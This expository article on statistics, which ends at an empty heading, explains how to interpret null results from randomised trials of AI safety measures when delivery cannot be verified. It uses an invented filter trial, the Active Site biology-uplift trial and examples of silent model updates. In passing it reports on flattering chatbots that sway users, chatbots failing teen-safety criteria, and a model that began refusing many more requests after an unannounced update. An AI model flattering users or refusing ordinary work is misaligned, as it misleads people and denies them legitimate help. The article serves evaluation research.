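# Interpreting null results from randomised trials of AI safety measures when delivery of the treatment cannot be verified

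## What a randomised trial of an AI safety measure assigns, delivers and measures

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a treatment. An AI safety measure is a treatment meant to make an AI system less harmful or its users less vulnerable to harm, such as a filter on a chatbot's replies, a warning above the chat window, or a different way of training the model. Researchers assign people at random to two groups, apply the measure to one, leave the other as it was, and compare the outcomes. If the difference is too small to distinguish from chance, the trial has a null result.

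Randomisation determines only which people or accounts are supposed to get a safety measure. They may not actually get it, and on a commercial chatbot the company that runs the service may be the only party that can know whether they did. A null result can therefore mean either that the measure doesn't work or that it wasn't delivered as assigned.

In an invented trial, a company picks 10,000 of 20,000 chatbot accounts at random and assigns them a filter that rewrites harmful replies before the user sees them. (*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, tests a real filter of this kind under the name "output refinement".) Over the next month, users of 1,000 comparison accounts (10.0%) and 960 assigned accounts (9.6%) see at least one harmful reply.

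### What the random draw secures

The standard definition of "effect" here comes from the potential-outcomes framework, which *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) sets out in detail. Each account has two potential outcomes for the month, Y(1) with the filter and Y(0) without it. The causal effect of the filter on that account is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because the account goes through the month only once, either with the filter or without it.

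Random assignment gets round the problem for averages. Since the lots ignore everything about the accounts, the comparison group shows, luck aside, what would have happened to the assigned group without the assignment. The difference between the two group averages is then an unbiased estimate: over all the ways the lots could have fallen, it averages out at the true average effect. How far luck can push it in any one draw depends on the spread of outcomes and the size of the groups:

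standard error = √(s₀²/N₀ + s₁²/N₁)

where s² is the variance of the outcome within a group and N the number of units in it. For a yes/no outcome that occurs at rate p, the variance is close to p(1 − p). The filter trial therefore has a standard error of √(0.100 × 0.900/10,000 + 0.096 × 0.904/10,000), or about 0.42 percentage points. The observed gap of 0.4 points is smaller than that. If assignment did nothing at all, luck alone would still produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in three.

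All this assumes that one account's treatment doesn't affect the other accounts. If it does, each account has a separate potential outcome for every possible pattern of assignment across all 20,000 accounts. The assumption can easily fail on a chatbot. For example, if the company uses the replies that the filter catches to retrain the model that serves everybody, the comparison accounts benefit from the filter too.

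### What researchers can randomise

The units in a trial can be accounts, people, single conversations or training runs. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none, and those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks. When the units are conversations, the same user can have the filter in one conversation and not in the next. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) also compared conversations, though in an evaluation with simulated teenagers. Across 32,555 chats, chatbots failed 24.9% of the safety criteria when a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) told them to expect teenagers, and 43.3% without that instruction. When the units are training runs, researchers train several copies of a model and randomly choose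 which copies get the new method.

Few randomised trials of safety measures have been published. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put warning banners above a chatbot that flattered its users and, with 2,610 participants, found no reliable reduction in its influence on them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report that a short warning reduced the belief change produced by a persuasive chatbot by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%) across two experiments with 3,208 Americans. That paper has not yet been peer reviewed. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 200 older Chinese adults screenshots of a chatbot with or without source labels and a reminder to check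 the answer. Those who saw the additions reported a stronger intention to check (4.72 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale).

In all three, the researchers ran the survey and put the measure on the participant's screen themselves, so delivery was about as certain as it can be. Delivery can be less certain for a filter inside a commercial product, because the people who analyse the outcome may not be involved in running the filter.

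In most randomised trials involving AI, the treatment is the AI system itself rather than a safety measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines its subject as trials that measure the causal effect of AI access or use. Such trials are still useful here because delivery of their treatments fails in much the same ways.

### From assignment to outcome

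Between the lots and the result lies a chain. Assignment is the condition that randomisation gives to a unit. Delivery means that whoever runs the measure really applies it to that unit. Receipt means that the unit takes it up, for instance that a user reads the warning. Only after that can the measure change the outcome. (The statistical literature often says "receipt of treatment" for delivery and receipt together, which does no harm when a nurse hands a patient a pill and watches the patient swallow it.)

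A trial can assign a safety measure and fail to deliver it, even when every setting shows that it is on. ChatGPT has a feature that should alert parents when a teenager seems to be in serious distress. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* describes a product test of this feature by Common Sense Media, not a randomised trial. Using newly created teen accounts linked to parents, the testers spent up to an hour at a time discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, and none of these conversations triggered an alert. Older accounts with weeks of relevant history did eventually trigger one. If a trial had randomly assigned new accounts to have this feature and counted how often parents stepped in, parents in the assigned group might have received no alerts even though the feature was on.

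A measure can also be delivered but not used. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a trial of AI-assisted work involving 238 physicians at UCLA. The trial tested two AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the notes. Roughly 15% of the physicians who were given a scribe never used it, and the scribes were used in only about 30–34% of visits. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%. The other had no statistically significant effect (estimate −1.7%, 95% interval −9.4% to +5.9%), but this null result is compatible with a reduction almost as large as the first scribe's.

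Delivery of a warning can be easy to confuse with its receipt. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension in which a second language model checks each chatbot reply and a small marker below the reply shows whether the model found a problem. The explanation opens only when the user clicks on the marker, and the user can pause the whole tool. A trial that records only who had the extension installed therefore can't establish who saw the marker or who read the explanation.

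Finally, people can take in a measure without changing what they do. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, all participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with the same flattering chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed. The two banners that warned of flattery lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, so at least some participants must have read them. Yet participants remained about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as willing to repair the conflict. A small effect on the conviction of being right is still possible, because the intervals for these two banners reach 0.19 and 0.20 standard deviations, slightly beyond the preset smallest effect of interest of 0.15. The plainest banner, "This chatbot is AI, not human", did not shift any of the perception ratings, so those ratings cannot show whether people read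 it and were unmoved or never looked at it.

### Who can vouch for delivery

"Unverifiable" is a matter of degree, and four grades are worth keeping apart.

The strongest evidence of delivery comes from a check by someone with no stake in the result, such as an auditor with access to the servers or an outside researcher who probes the service through test accounts. Probing covers only the accounts that the researcher controls.

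At the next grade down, only the provider has a record of delivery. The company that keeps these logs also built the measure, though the logs may still be accurate. A log entry showing that the filter was switched on for an account is also weaker evidence than stored copies of a reply from before and after rewriting.

Self-report is weaker evidence than that. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial of AI advice, rather than of a safety measure, in which 75% of participants who had talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice. Those reports may be accurate, but people's accounts of their own dealings with AI can be badly wrong. Lobentanzer describes a trial by the evaluation organisation METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster.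 The programmers misjudged the tools' effect, which is different from misremembering whether they had used them, but their error is still a reason not to treat questionnaire answers as precise measurements.

At the lowest level of verification, nobody observed delivery. A reader of a published trial can be in the same position even when the researchers did check, because write-ups often omit or under-report model versions, settings and the monitoring of compliance, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes.

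Only the top grade is verification in the strict sense. Even at that grade, one check on the first day is not enough, because a model update or a changed safety filter can alter the treatment halfway through a study. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about trials of AI's effect on human performance, uses the term "intervention fidelity" for the match between the treatment specified and the treatment delivered.

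### Accounts that comply and accounts that do not

Z is an account's assignment (1 if it is randomly assigned the filter, 0 if not) and W is delivery. An account has two potential deliveries, just as it has two potential outcomes. W(1) is whether the filter would run if the account were assigned to it, and W(0) is whether the filter would run if the account were not. Athey and Imbens use these two values to sort units into four types. The causes in the last column are invented to fit the filter trial.

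| Type | Filter runs if assigned | Filter runs if not assigned | A possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complier | yes | no | The switch works as intended |
| Never-taker | no | no | An old version of the app bypasses the filter |
| Always-taker | yes | yes | A school has already turned the filter on for its pupils |
| Defier | no | yes | A software error reverses the switch |

The names come from trials with people, who can refuse a pill. Account holders in the filter trial don't choose whether the filter runs and may not know about the trial. No one can determine a single account's type, even from perfect logs. If an account is assigned the filter and the filter runs, the account may be a complier or an always-taker, and telling which would require observing it over the same month under the opposite assignment.

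A group's delivery share is the fraction of the group to which the measure was delivered. The delivery contrast, written π, is the delivery share in the assigned group minus the share in the comparison group. If the filter ran on 70% of the assigned accounts and 5% of the comparison accounts, π is 0.65.

Comparing accounts by random assignment, 9.6% against 10.0%, estimates the effect of assignment, known as the intention-to-treat effect. We can make this estimate without knowing which accounts received the filter. Estimating the effect of the filter itself, on the accounts where assignment determined whether they received it, requires a value for π and two further assumptions.

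Monotonicity is the assumption that there are no defiers. Under it, the accounts that receive the measure are compliers and always-takers in the assigned group and only always-takers in the comparison group, so π is exactly the share of compliers. Athey and Imbens find the assumption very plausible in ordinary trials, since being assigned a treatment gives people more reason to take it. But incentives don't affect whether a server delivers a measure, and a reversed switch can turn a whole batch of accounts into defiers, so in software monotonicity is something to check in the code.

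The exclusion restriction is the assumption that assignment affects the outcome only through delivery. Assignment must therefore have no effect on the outcomes of never-takers or always-takers. Random assignment does not guarantee this, and Athey and Imbens call it a strong assumption whose plausibility needs arguing case by case. In the filter trial, it would fail if the company sent replies to all assigned accounts through an extra server that slowed them down, even for accounts where the filter never ran. Users who tired of waiting would chat less and so see fewer harmful replies, even without any rewriting.

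If both assumptions hold, the effect of assignment and π determine the complier effect, which is the average effect on the compliers (also called the complier average causal effect, CACE, or local average treatment effect, LATE). The trial provides no evidence about what the filter would do for never-takers, since none of them received it.

Suppose the company publishes the two percentages but no record of delivery. The filter may have run on all 10,000 assigned accounts and prevented very little. It may have run on only one in ten of those accounts and cut their rate from 10% to 6%, which also gives 9.6% for the whole group. It may have run on most of the comparison accounts as well, in which case 10.0% is not the rate without a filter. Or it may have worked moderately well everywhere it was meant to run, but 20,000 accounts were too few to detect the effect. How much can anyone learn about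 the filter without knowing which of these happened?

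## What a null result rules out, and how undelivered treatment weakens it

Even with no record of delivery, the filter trial puts limits on the effect of assignment. The estimate is −0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.42. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate:

−0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.42, or about −1.2 to +0.4 percentage points

If the company repeated the trial many times and computed an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect of assignment. By that standard, the data are consistent with assignment to the filter having any effect from a 1.2-point cut in harmful exposure to a 0.4-point rise, including no effect, but not with a 3-point cut.

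### Not significant does not mean small

This result is non-significant because the interval includes zero, which can happen when the effect is tiny or when the trial is too small to estimate it precisely. Reporting it as "the filter had no effect" would be what *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a primer for researchers in the life and natural sciences, calls a fundamental misinterpretation. If the filter trial had found the same two percentages with only 1,000 accounts in each group, the interval would have run from −3.0 to +2.2 points. That result would also be non-significant, but it would leave open much larger effects than the actual trial does.

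Before a trial, researchers usually judge whether it is big enough by its minimum detectable effect. *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials, defines this as the smallest true effect that has a stated chance, usually 80%, of producing a significant result. For an 80% chance, it is about 2.8 standard errors. Jakiela's lecture slides, *Power Calculations*, explain this as the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed to pass that threshold 80% of the time. In the filter trial, the minimum detectable effect is 1.2 points.

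The minimum detectable effect of 1.2 points is for planning and is easy to misuse afterwards. Once the data are in, the interval is the better guide to what the trial rules out. If the true effect were exactly 1.2 points, one trial in five would still fail to detect it. The minimum detectable effect also doesn't depend on what the trial found. If the assigned accounts had done 0.4 points worse instead of better, it would still have been 1.2 points, but the interval would have run from −0.4 to +1.2 and ruled out any cut larger than 0.4 points.

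*Making 'null effects' informative* notes, for clinical research, that no test can confirm a difference of exactly zero, so researchers who claim that an effect is negligible have to say what counts as negligible. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure. The researcher chooses the smallest effect of interest, m, and runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true effect is −m or lower and one of the hypothesis that it is +m or higher. A researcher who can reject both at the 5% level concludes that the effect is smaller than m in either direction. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m.

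For the filter trial, the 90% interval runs from about −1.1 to +0.3 points. If the company decided beforehand that a cut of less than 1.5 points would not justify the computing cost, the trial has shown that the effect of assignment is negligible. If it set the threshold at 1 point, the trial is inconclusive, because the data are consistent with both no effect and an effect big enough to matter.

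Real trials produce both outcomes. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis of experiments that included AI advice, tested two non-significant results against a threshold of 0.20 standard deviations. The estimate of 0.015 passed easily, while the estimate of −0.102 narrowly failed (p = 0.051) and would have passed at a threshold of 0.25.

A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the data can often get the answer they want. In the filter trial, a threshold of 1.1 points would be just large enough to pass the test. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) adds that it remains unclear how much bias the late choice introduces. A threshold that is too large also makes the claim meaningless, and one that is too small makes the test hard to pass even when the effect is tiny.

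Many published null results fail even lenient equivalence tests. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) re-examined 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from top economics journals and found that 36% to 63% of the estimates behind them failed, depending on the test.

### From the effect of assignment to the effect of the filter

Everything so far concerns the effect of assigning the filter. Now suppose the filter ran on only one in five assigned accounts and on no comparison accounts, so the delivery contrast π is 0.2. The 0.4-point difference is then an average over 10,000 accounts, 8,000 of which had no filter.

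To connect this average to what the filter did where it ran, divide the accounts into the four types. Let c, n, a and d be the shares of compliers, never-takers, always-takers and defiers, and let E with the matching subscript be the average change in outcome when accounts of that type move from the comparison group to the assigned group. Then

effect of assignment = c·E_c + n·E_n + a·E_a + d·E_d

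This is only a weighted average, but it assumes that accounts don't affect one another. Random assignment lets the trial estimate the left-hand side.

The exclusion restriction sets E_n and E_a to zero and makes E_c the effect of the filter itself on the compliers. What remains is

effect of assignment = c·E_c + d·E_d

Monotonicity sets d to zero, so that π, which is c − d in general, equals c. Therefore

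effect of assignment = π × complier effect

Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by π gives the complier effect under the five conditions listed in *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects* (Bansak, 2016): no interference between units, random assignment, the exclusion restriction, a non-zero π and monotonicity.

With π = 0.2, the estimate for the filter becomes −0.4/0.2 = −2.0 points, and dividing both ends of the interval by 0.2 gives about −6.1 to +2.1 points. Where it ran, the filter may have prevented more than half of the harmful exposure, or it may have increased exposure by about 2 points. The division makes the interval five times as wide but doesn't change the evidence against zero, so an interval that included zero before still includes it.

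This calculation treats π as a known number. That is harmless here, because with 10,000 accounts in each group, chance would move an estimated 20% delivery share by less than one percentage point either way, though errors in the delivery records could move it further. In a small trial, treating π as known can mislead. Bansak shows that the precision of an estimated complier effect also depends on nine other quantities that nobody knows before the trial, such as the spread of outcomes among never-takers. He therefore computes a range for the trial's power (its chance of detecting a given effect) from the sample size, π and the size of the effect in standardised units.

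A low π also magnifies the bias from any violation of the exclusion restriction. Suppose the slow extra server alone lowers harmful exposure by 0.3 points across the assigned accounts. The effect of assignment includes those 0.3 points, and dividing by a π of 0.2 turns them into 1.5 points of benefit wrongly attributed to the filter.

Defiers can hide an effect completely. Suppose a faulty switch makes 60% of the accounts compliers and 40% defiers, so π is again 0.2. When it runs, the filter lowers the rate of harm by 4 points among compliers and 6 points among defiers. Assignment turns the filter on for compliers, which lowers the overall rate by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points, and off for defiers, which raises it by 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points. The effect of assignment is therefore zero, and no increase in sample size would reveal that the filter helps every account on which it runs.

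### The breakdown share

Often nobody knows π well enough to do the division. It is then more useful to turn the calculation round and ask how low π could be before the null result stopped ruling out an effect that somebody cares about. That value is the breakdown share:

breakdown share = largest benefit inside the interval for the effect of assignment ÷ benefit in question

A filter that cuts the rate of harmful exposure from 10% to 5% has a benefit of 5 percentage points, so the breakdown share is 1.22/5, or about 0.24. If π is above 0.24, a 5-point complier effect would mean an effect of assignment of more than 1.2 points, which the trial rules out. If π is lower, the filter may halve harmful exposure on every account it reaches, and the null result is no reason to doubt that it does.

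| Reduction by the filter, where it runs | Breakdown share |
| --- | --- |
| 10 points (no harmful exposure left) | 0.12 |
| 5 points | 0.24 |
| 2.5 points | 0.49 |
| 1.5 points | 0.82 |
| 1 point | None: even full delivery leaves it open |

A reader can use the table with only the published interval and some reason to believe that π is above or below a given threshold. If an outside check shows that the filter ran on at least half of the assigned accounts and at most a tenth of the comparison accounts, π is at least 0.4. That is enough to rule out a halving of harm but not a reduction of 2.5 points. Like the division, the breakdown share relies on the exclusion restriction and monotonicity, so it would also fail in the trial with the faulty switch.

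Checking delivery in the comparison group matters as much as checking it in the assigned group. A π of 0.2 can mean that the treatment reached 20% of the assigned group and none of the comparison group, or 60% and 40%. The interval for the complier effect is −6.1 to +2.1 in both cases. Someone who knew only that the filter ran on 60% of the assigned accounts might divide by 0.6, get −2.0 to +0.7, and conclude that the filter can't have a large effect.

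Contamination also changes how large a cut is needed to halve harm. If 40% of the comparison accounts had the filter, and the filter halves harm on every account, that group's 10.0% rate implies an unfiltered rate of 12.5%, since 12.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 10. Halving harm then means a cut of 6.25 points, and the breakdown share for it falls from 0.24 to just under 0.20. In a trial with 60% delivery and 40% contamination, the difference in delivery would be 0.20, almost exactly the breakdown share.

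### What a weak contrast costs in sample size

J-PAL's formula for the minimum detectable effect accounts for delivery in both groups by dividing the usual formula by the delivery contrast. At π = 0.2, the smallest effect of the filter itself that the trial could reliably detect is about 6 points, instead of 1.2.

Standard errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so making up for the lost factor of π takes a sample 1/π² times as large. That means four times as many accounts at π = 0.5, 25 times as many at 0.2 and 100 times as many at 0.1. At π = 0.2, the company would need 500,000 accounts instead of 20,000 to have the usual chance of detecting a 1.2-point effect of the filter. The economist David McKenzie calls this the inverse-square rule in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*. In his own financial education experiment,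 only 0.8% of the people offered the programme took it up, so by this rule the trial would need more than 15,000 times the sample of one with full take-up.

The rule assumes that the average effect on compliers stays the same as π falls. In an example McKenzie bases on his experiment, a trial with full take-up has a 99.7% chance of detecting the effect. At 50% take-up, the chance drops to 64.7% if take-up is unrelated to how much people benefit, but only to 90.4% if exactly the people who benefit most take up the treatment, because the average effect on compliers is then larger. At 5% take-up, the chance is very low in both cases.

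A filter on a company's servers probably gets little of this relief, because nobody chooses it expecting to benefit. It may even do worse than the rule. If the filter tends to crash in very long conversations, and those contain most of the harmful replies, the compliers are the accounts with the least to gain. McKenzie mentions a similar case in which the worst-managed firms may not realise that they need help.

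Planning for dilution requires a guess about π, which can be wrong. *The Trial within Cohorts (TwiCs) study design in oncology* (2022) discusses cancer trials in which researchers randomly select patients from an existing group and offer them a treatment, which some refuse. In three such trials, the refusal rate differed from what the researchers had expected, and they had to revise the sample size mid-trial. The paper passes on advice to calculate the sample size under several possible refusal rates or to run a pilot first. Those researchers could count refusals, but if nobody can observe delivery, nobody will notice during the trial that the sample has become too small.

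### When dilution makes a result less cautious

Statisticians often describe the effect of assignment as conservative, because incomplete delivery pulls it towards zero. A trial that finds an effect despite poor delivery is then more convincing. *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (2019) points out that this reasoning applies only to trials against a placebo. In a trial that compares two active treatments, one may reach its group more reliably than the other.

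Suppose a company tests two filters against each other, and the rate of harmful exposure is 10% without either. Filter A lowers the rate by 5 percentage points where it runs, and it runs on 90% of the accounts assigned to it. Filter B lowers the rate by 9 points where it runs, but it runs on only half of its accounts. Each filter therefore lowers the overall rate in its group by 4.5 points, and the trial finds no difference even though B is nearly twice as effective where it runs. If B had run on slightly more accounts, it could have come out ahead, and if it had run on slightly fewer, A could have.

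Dilution does more damage when the aim is to show no difference. *The Trial within Cohorts (TwiCs) study design in oncology* warns that the effect of assignment is anti-conservative in non-inferiority trials, which try to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. A company might run such a trial to show that a cheaper filter is as safe as its current one. If the cheaper filter never replaces the old one on the assigned accounts, both groups use the old filter and the trial will tend to find that the switch did no harm.

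An equivalence test has the same weakness. With 10,000 accounts in each group, a 10% rate of harmful exposure and a threshold of 1.5 percentage points, a change that reached no accounts would pass as equivalent about 94% of the time. Larger samples raise that chance towards 100%.

### The Active Site trial

In 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site ran a trial that recorded delivery carefully and still produced an imprecise null. The treatment was AI assistance, not a safety measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks over eight weeks, without human guidance. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was whether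 a participant completed all three core tasks. Among the study staff, only the two coordinators who collected the samples knew who was in which group.

The researchers supplied the laptops and phones that participants worked on. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked AI tools for the internet group, and monitoring software recorded what people in both groups used. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group said they had used AI for help at some point, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The survey has no answer from another seven. Even if all seven had used AI, contamination would be 11 out of 76, or 14%, so the delivery contrast for access was at least about 0.85, provided everyone in the AI group had access.

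Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access may have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site itself notes that one or two lucky participants can change such a result.

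The low success rate caused this imprecision. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and chose a sample size that would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. With so few successes in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Better records of who used AI could not have raised these chances.

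What the trial rules out depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. That interval excludes both the planned gain of 21.6 points and the 15-point gain (from 12.0% to 27.0%) predicted in a survey of experts and experienced forecasters. As ratios, however, the planned and predicted gains are 2.1 and 2.25, and both lie inside the ratio's interval, which ends at 2.62. The trial is good evidence against the large absolute gains that people expected, but it does not rule out that AI doubles a small chance of success.

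The result rules out both predictions in points even after allowing for imperfect delivery of access. The breakdown share is 6.9/21.6, or 0.32, for the planned gain and 6.9/15, or 0.46, for the forecast, and the delivery contrast was well above both. A gain of 5 points has no breakdown share, because the result would not have ruled it out even with perfect delivery.

After seeing how few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. For a typical task, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks in sequence, it gives 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Both estimates suggest a modest benefit, but their ranges include no benefit. Active Site's public summary gives 0.69 to 2.4 as its best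 estimate, which matches the model's range for the core tasks and is much narrower than the range from the raw counts. The model is more precise because it uses each task to inform the estimates for the others, which is reasonable if AI helps about equally with all of them. However, an analysis chosen after the main one has turned out uninformative deserves less weight.

On one of the individual tasks, the result was statistically significant in only one of two analyses, although the estimated effects were almost the same. Among everyone randomised, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a risk ratio of 1.25 (p = 0.059). The per-protocol analysis kept only the 128 people, 64 in each group, who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Their success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a risk ratio of 1.28 (p = 0.025). This comparison loses some of the protection of randomisation,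 because chance did not decide who kept attending. The p-value of 0.025 is also weak evidence because the task was one of several secondary outcomes that the researchers tested without correcting for multiple comparisons.

The researchers could control access to AI, but not how well people used it. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment. Even so, use within the AI group ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments), and 40% never uploaded an image. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR that trials like this one measure the combined effect of a model's capabilities and participants' ability to use it. He thinks they may therefore underestimate what AI can do for people who have learned to use it well.

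Hong and colleagues found no significant link between heavier AI use and success on the one task with enough successes to test. They take this as evidence against the simple view that more AI use brings better results. The estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence, since an increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Participants also chose how much to use AI, and those who were struggling may have asked it more often.

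If the treatment of interest is skilled use rather than access, the delivery contrast is no longer 0.85 but some unknown value. Suppose that three in ten people in the AI group used the models well and that access made no difference to the rest. The upper end of the interval for skilled users would then be 6.9/0.3, or 23 points, which would no longer rule out the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for. The assumption that access made no difference to the rest is doubtful, though, because bad advice from a chatbot can slow a novice down.

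## Whether each group got the AI system it was assigned

The delivery contrast depends only on which accounts a measure ran on. In the filter trial, the filter could run on every assigned account and no comparison account, so that π is 1, while the company replaces the underlying chatbot for some accounts. The comparison between the groups could then be wrong even though the delivery records looked perfect.

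Such a trial lacks treatment fidelity, the match between the planned treatment and the delivered one. For an AI system, Paskov and colleagues count the system prompt, safety filters and any plug-ins as part of the treatment, along with the model, because a change to any of them can alter the results and often comes without notice.

### The assumption of a single version

Writing Y(1) and Y(0) assumes that each condition has only one version. If the company serves two versions of the chatbot during the month, an account has a different Y(0) and a different Y(1) for each version, so "the effect of the filter" no longer has a single value. Statisticians usually combine this assumption with the assumption that accounts don't affect one another, and call the pair the stable unit treatment value assumption.

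Suppose the company counts harmful replies per 1,000 conversations and, during the trial, updates the chatbot to a safer version. The invented rates are:

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the filter | 10 | 5 |
| With the filter | 6 | 4 |

If the update reaches both groups at the same time, and half of each group's conversations come after it, the comparison group averages 7.5 harmful replies and the assigned group 5. The comparison is fair because only the filter differs between the groups, but the difference of −2.5 is the average of a cut of 4 on the old chatbot and a cut of 1 on the new one. A trial run on the new chatbot alone would have to detect a cut of only 1.

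Now suppose the update reaches only the comparison accounts, because the assigned accounts go through a separate server that still runs the old chatbot. The assigned group stays at 6. If four fifths of the comparison group's conversations come after the update, that group averages 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5, which is also 6. The trial finds no difference, even though the filter reduces harm on both versions. In general,

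measured difference = effect of the filter on the assigned group's chatbot + (unfiltered rate on the assigned group's chatbot − unfiltered rate on the comparison group's chatbot)

which here is −4 + (10 − 6) = 0. The part in brackets is bias. A larger sample would only estimate the misleading zero more precisely. Dividing by π doesn't help either, because the exclusion restriction no longer holds.

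Paskov and colleagues make the same distinction. If participants use materially different versions of the system at the same time, the trial may no longer isolate the effect of the treatment. If everyone gets an update together, the comparison can remain valid, but it estimates the effect of a changing system over a particular period. Such changes are more likely during a trial that lasts months than during a single afternoon session in a laboratory.

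Expert N, one of the 16 practitioners they interviewed, saw a model change while preparing a study. When the team began designing it, publicly available models could run code and install Python tools. Later, what was nominally the same model refused many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The study hadn't started, so the change didn't affect a comparison, but Expert N warned that an unnoticed update during a three-month study would mean "comparing apples and oranges".

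In a trial of AI access, an update like that reaches only the group with access. The comparison with people who have no AI is still fair. But a null result would apply to the model that refuses, and readers could easily mistake it for evidence about the more capable model the researchers had planned to test.

### Updates, misrouting and substitution

Providers often change an AI system without announcing it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users and that the provider doesn't disclose. Such an update can alter the system prompt, a safety classifier or the rule that decides which model answers which request, without changing the model's weights.

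Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models, and seven hosts that serve models from several companies, on what an outsider can learn from public documents and ordinary access. All nine companies give their models dated or numbered names, but a model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Only two of the nine publish a list of which dated version each general name currently points to. Seven of the nine also run a consumer chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated version the chatbot is using, so researchers who run a trial inside a chatbot can't look this up.

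None of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one the company evaluated for safety. This finding is about disclosure and doesn't show that any company served a different model from the one it evaluated. One person did the scoring, but a co-author then audited the evidence behind each score.

Where people access a model can also matter. Unlike OpenAI's own API, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default. If researchers tested a new filter on Azure without turning off the existing one, their comparison group would already have a filter.

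Misrouting is a different problem, because the provider may not know about it at the time. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2025 account of three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. If each request independently had a 16% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 20 requests would have a 97% chance of being affected at least once. Even so, misrouting at that rate would do little to explain a null result. Suppose the safety measure is a safer model, and 16% of the assigned group's requests go to the ordinary model instead. If the benefit is proportional to use, the effect of assignment shrinks by 16%, far less than the fivefold dilution in the filter trial at π = 0.2.

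Fallback, in which a provider may send some requests to a lighter model when demand is high, is more likely to affect the groups unequally. A safety measure that needs extra computing can use up capacity, and the accounts assigned to it then get the lighter model more often than the comparison accounts do. If the lighter model produces more harmful replies, the measure looks less effective than it is.

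A provider can also substitute a cheaper model on purpose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists as possible substitutes a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant and a quantised version, which stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have observed undisclosed substitutions at commercial gateways that resell access to models. A researcher who buys access through a reseller therefore has to trust the reseller as well as the provider.

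In one comparison, the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chishti and colleagues describe this as a change without a new version, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the comparison explicitly used different versions. The drop is a reason to care about versions because it shows how much two can differ, but it isn't an example of a silent update.

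### Testing whether a served model has changed

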